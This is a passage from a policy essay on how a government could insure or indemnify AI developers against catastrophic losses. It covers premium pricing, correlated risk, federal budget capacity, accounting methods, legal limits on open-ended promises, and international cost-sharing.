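In the running example, each developer has a 0.1 percent annual chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and pays a premium of $1 billion a year. Five developers would build a reserve of $50 billion in ten years, ignoring interest. That equals the expected loss over the decade, so the price is fair. But the actual loss will almost certainly be either nothing or at least $1 trillion. If the developers' risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is:

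1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9 percent

There is about a 95 percent chance that the program pays nothing and a 4.9 percent chance that the reserve covers a twentieth of the loss or less. If the disaster came in the first year, the reserve would hold only $5 billion. Future premiums couldn't fill the gap either, because the interest on $950 billion borrowed at 5 percent would be $47.5 billion a year, more than nine times what the developers pay.

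Developers use similar methods and could share a flaw, so their risks may not be independent. In the extreme case where all five fail together or not at all, the chance of a disaster during the decade falls to 1 percent, but the loss is $5 trillion. The expected loss is still $50 billion, but the reserve would cover only a hundredth of the actual loss if the disaster happened.

The government would normally have to tax or borrow even to pay out the $50 billion, because federal funds hold Treasury bonds and the government has already spent the cash it received for them. The premiums help only by leaving the national debt about 0.1 percent smaller than it would have been. If the government spent them on safety research, as Trout recommends, they wouldn't reduce the debt.

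### The price of bearing the risk

If taxpayers' risk isn't free, the premium should include a charge for it. Bohn (2010), in *Comment on "The Cost of Risk to the Government*, gives the standard formula for the value of an uncertain future payment *x*:

*V* = E[*x*] / (1 + *r*) + Cov(*u*, *x*)

The first term is the expected payment, discounted at the safe interest rate *r*. In the second, *u* is the value of an extra dollar, which is higher when people are poorer. If the payment has nothing to do with the state of the economy, the covariance is zero and the expected loss is the right price. For a rare disaster that makes everyone poorer, ignoring interest, the formula reduces to roughly:

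premium = *p* × *L* × *w*, where *w* = (1 − *d*)^(−*γ*)

Here *w* is how much more a dollar is worth after the disaster than before it, *d* is the fraction by which people's consumption falls, and *γ* measures their aversion to risk. A $1 trillion loss is about 3 percent of a year's US output. If consumption falls by that much and *γ* is 3, *w* is about 1.1, and the $1 billion premium should rise to $1.1 billion. A $10 trillion loss is about 31 percent of a year's output, which makes *w* about 3. Economists disagree about *γ*, and doubling it to 6 raises *w* to 1.2 for the smaller loss and about 9 for the larger.

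These figures suggest that the government has an advantage over private investors in covering a $1 trillion disaster, but perhaps not a $10 trillion one. Buyers of the catastrophe bonds that Reti and Weil propose would want to be paid five to seven times the expected loss. A government could cover the smaller disaster for perhaps 10 or 20 percent above the expected loss, but its true cost for the larger one might be as high as the investors' price.

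For the smaller disaster, the surcharge matters much less than the estimate of *p*. Bohn suspects that this is true of most federal loans and guarantees. It is even more likely to be true of AI, because forecasters disagree so widely about the risk.

### Three losses beside the federal budget

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the US government collected $5.40 trillion and spent $7.40 trillion, according to *US annual budget gap hits nearly $2 trillion, largest in 5 years* (Burns, 2026). The deficit was $1.99 trillion, and the total debt had passed $40 trillion.

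| Loss | Share of 2026 revenue | Share of 2026 deficit | Share of total debt | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.03% | Half a day of federal spending |
| $1 trillion | 19% | 50% | 2.5% | 1.25 times the Paycheck Protection Program |
| $10 trillion | 185% | 500% | 25% | 3.6 times the deficit in fiscal 2021 |

A developer with $50 billion in assets could pay for the $10 billion accident itself. If it paid the first $50 billion of the $1 trillion loss, the government would owe $950 billion. *After a summer of reorganizing public debt* (Pringle, 2026) reports that the Treasury borrowed more than $100 billion a week in October 2026. At that rate, it could borrow the $950 billion in less than ten weeks. The government also ran a $2.77 trillion deficit in fiscal 2021, while paying for pandemic relief. A payout of this size therefore looks affordable, though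 painful.

The government is in a worse fiscal position now than it was before the pandemic. Burns reports that spending to service the debt reached a record $1.36 trillion in fiscal 2026. In October, yields on 10-year and 30-year Treasury bonds reached their highest levels in 24 years, according to Harring's *U.S. budget deficit swells to almost $2 trillion for fiscal 2026* (2026). Debt held by the public, which excludes what the government owes its own funds, was 99.8 percent of annual output in September 2025, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025).

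Another $10 trillion would push that figure to around 130 percent, even if the disaster didn't reduce output. At 5 percent, interest on the new debt would be $500 billion a year, more than half of what the government spends on defense. Investors would probably demand a higher rate. The government would then have to rely more on tax increases, spending cuts or inflation, and the victims would bear some of those costs too.

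### A shrinking tax base

The government already has a large financial interest in AI companies through the tax system. *Fair-Value Budgeting* (Falkenheim 2021), a CBO working paper, compares taxing dividends to owning part of a company. Taxes on capital gains resemble a stock option, because the Treasury shares investors' gains but limits their deductions for losses. If a catastrophe caused AI share prices to collapse, this revenue would fall just as the government had to pay for the damage.

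If a recession after the disaster cut federal receipts by 10 percent for two years, the government would lose about $1.1 trillion, more than the $950 billion it would owe under the indemnity. Most of that loss would occur even without an indemnity, but the loss would limit how much the government could afford to pay.

A reserve for AI disasters therefore shouldn't hold shares in AI companies. The 5 percent stake that OpenAI offered the government would be a poor reserve for the same reason. The state should also make developers back their retention with cash or government bonds, since their own shares might be worthless when they had to pay.

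The tax base might hold up better than this. An accident at one developer could send customers to its competitors, and investors often buy Treasury bonds in a crisis, which lowers the government's borrowing costs. They did so in 2008, but it is much less certain that they would after a disaster that badly damaged the United States itself.

### How the budget would record the promise

An indemnity is a contingent liability, a sum the government will owe only if a specified event occurs. Under cash accounting, which the US budget uses for most activities, it appears in the budget only when money changes hands. Accrual accounting records the expected cost when the government makes the commitment. CBO's *Cash and Accrual Measures in Federal Budgeting* identifies loans and loan guarantees as the main federal activities budgeted on an accrual basis.

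The federal government mostly accounts for insurance on a cash basis. The law that introduced accrual accounting for loans exempts deposit, pension, flood and crop insurance by name (PolicyRisk, *Title 2, §661e*). An AI indemnity is neither a loan nor a loan guarantee, so it would probably get cash accounting too unless Congress chose otherwise.

CBO also uses a third method, fair value, which adds the cost of market risk to the expected cost. The table applies the three methods to the running example in a year without a disaster. Expected claims are $5 billion, and the fair-value row adds 10 percent for risk.

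| Method | Five developers pay the full $5 billion | Five developers pay half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash | $5 billion gain | $2.5 billion gain |
| Accrual | No gain or loss | $2.5 billion cost |
| Fair value | $0.5 billion cost | $3 billion cost |

Cash accounting makes even a half-price indemnity look profitable, which would give Congress a reason to create one and little reason to fix the price. CBO's forecasts are better because they include expected payments, but they usually cover only ten years. If the government paid claims in ten equal yearly installments, starting in the year of the disaster, on average only 55 percent of the money for disasters in the first decade would be paid within that decade. If premiums and expected claims for that decade were each $50 billion, the program would appear to save $22.5 billion.

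For existing programs, the choice of method can turn an estimated saving into a cost. CBO estimated that about $1.9 trillion of new federal loans and guarantees in one year would save $12.5 billion under the official rules but cost $52.6 billion at fair value, according to the National Taxpayers Union, a group that campaigns for lower taxes.

Falkenheim suggests three tests for when fair value is worth using: whether the government has made a binding commitment, whether anyone can estimate the cost accurately, and whether the result would differ much from the usual estimate. A contractual AI indemnity would pass the first and probably the last, but it might well fail the second. If an agency estimated each developer's risk at 0.01 percent when the true figure was 0.1 percent, it would charge the five developers a total of $500 million a year. Accrual accounting would show the program breaking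 even, while taxpayers took on $4.5 billion a year in unrecorded expected losses.

Even a rough estimate of the expected cost would give Congress more information than a cash figure that leaves out the risk. In *Budget Issues* (1997), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that the budget report the expected cost of insurance alongside the cash figures. GAO was still calling for better reporting in *Fiscal Exposures* (2019), which counted 148 federal activities that could require future payments.

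### Legal limits on open-ended promises

An agency couldn't offer this indemnity without permission from Congress. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit money Congress hasn't appropriated, unless another law allows it, and an unlimited indemnity could exceed any appropriation. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court relied partly on this rule when it rejected a claim by manufacturers of Agent Orange, a herbicide US forces sprayed in Vietnam, who wanted the government to reimburse them for a settlement with veterans. Defense contractors can receive unlimited indemnities only because Public Law 85-804 makes an exception.

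Guidance elsewhere focuses on disclosing such promises. Under the most advanced practice in the International Monetary Fund's *Fiscal Transparency Code*, a government publishes all its guarantees every year, names the beneficiaries, discloses how likely it is to have to pay, and sets a legal maximum. To get approval from Britain's Treasury for a large or unusual contingent liability, a department must explain why the promise is needed, how much it could cost, how the department will limit the risk, and whether the government could afford to pay. Under a similar process, officials would see the AI program's $1 trillion worst case alongside its $1 billion annual premium before anyone signed.

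### Would a later Congress pay?

A disaster might come 30 years after the law passes, when Congress has other priorities and the developer is widely hated. The developer would want the government to keep its promise, because court judgments could otherwise bankrupt it. But victims have more at stake, because without the government's money they would bear most of the loss themselves.

The strongest protection is a standing appropriation, which lets an agency pay without a new vote in Congress. Falkenheim notes that most federal loan programs have one for unexpected costs, and a lender can sue if the government breaks a loan guarantee. By contrast, the indemnity for space launches is paid only if Congress provides the money after an accident.

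Without a standing appropriation, the government can take years to pay what it owes. The Affordable Care Act promised to share health insurers' losses from 2014 to 2016, but Congress then blocked most of the money. In *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that the government still owed the insurers about $12 billion because the law said it "shall pay". By then, some of them had already closed. Injured people would be even less able to wait that long, so an AI indemnity law should authorize immediate partial payments and let victims sue the government directly.

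Congress could also declare that the "full faith and credit" of the United States stands behind the indemnity. This would make it harder to argue later that victims can collect only from the program's own fund. But the declaration wouldn't provide cash, and neither would a standing appropriation if the Treasury had reached its legal borrowing limit. Congress set that limit at $41.1 trillion in 2025. When the debt passed $40 trillion in August 2026, a $950 billion payout would have used most of the borrowing still allowed.

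A reserve fund can pay the first claims while Congress arranges the rest. But a large fund that goes unused for decades is tempting to spend, or to use as an excuse for cutting premiums, as Congress did with deposit insurance.

### Would a ceiling hold?

Taxpayers worry that Congress will pay more than it promised. A ceiling on the indemnity limits only what GAO's *Fiscal Exposures* (2013) calls explicit exposures, which the government is legally required to pay. It doesn't limit implicit exposures, which arise from expectations or past practice.

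Suppose the indemnity is capped at $1 trillion and there is a 0.01 percent chance each year of a $10 trillion disaster. The indemnity's expected cost for that disaster is $100 million a year. If there is a 50 percent chance that Congress would respond by giving victims another $4 trillion, that relief adds an expected $200 million a year. A premium that covered only the indemnity would then collect a third of the expected federal cost.

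The government could charge developers for the risk of harm above the ceiling without promising to pay for that harm, as it would for extinction. Developers would then still have a reason to prevent the largest disasters. The law should set in advance how victims will share the money if claims exceed the ceiling. Otherwise the first people to sue could take all of it, and everyone else would have a strong case for payments above the ceiling.

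Congress might both delay payments to unpopular claimants and later exceed the ceiling to help sympathetic ones. A standing appropriation addresses the delay, but no current law can stop a future Congress from paying more than the ceiling.

### Smaller countries and harm abroad

For a country with an economy a tenth the size of the United States', a $1 trillion loss would be about 31 percent of annual output, the same burden as a $10 trillion loss for the United States. For a country a hundredth the size, it would be more than three years of output. Many smaller countries also have to borrow in foreign currencies, which becomes more expensive if their own currency falls after a disaster. They could credibly promise to pay for a serious accident, but not for an extreme one.

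Most countries have no frontier developer to charge premiums, although a pandemic or cyberattack caused by AI could reach them from abroad. The United States would have to decide whether its program covers foreign victims. If three-quarters of a $1 trillion loss fell outside the country, covering only domestic victims would cut the bill to $250 billion.

The premium should still reflect the whole loss. If it were based only on domestic harm, it would be $250 million a year, and the $200 million safety measure that halves the risk would save the developer $125 million. The developer wouldn't buy the measure, and Americans would be less safe too.

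Countries have agreed to share the cost of some cross-border accidents. Under the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, which took effect in 2015, members contribute to a common fund if an accident exhausts the host country's required compensation. They pay mostly in proportion to their nuclear capacity, and half the fund is reserved for victims outside the host country. An AI treaty could base contributions on where developers train or sell their models. The nuclear fund is a model for dividing costs among countries, but it would provide a few hundred million dollars at most, too little to cover a very large loss.

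A 1972 treaty on space objects goes further by making the launching country liable for damage on the ground, even if a private company owns the rocket. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. A similar rule for AI would give the home country a reason to charge developers for harm abroad. But that country would first have to agree to the rule, and the United States would have the most to lose.
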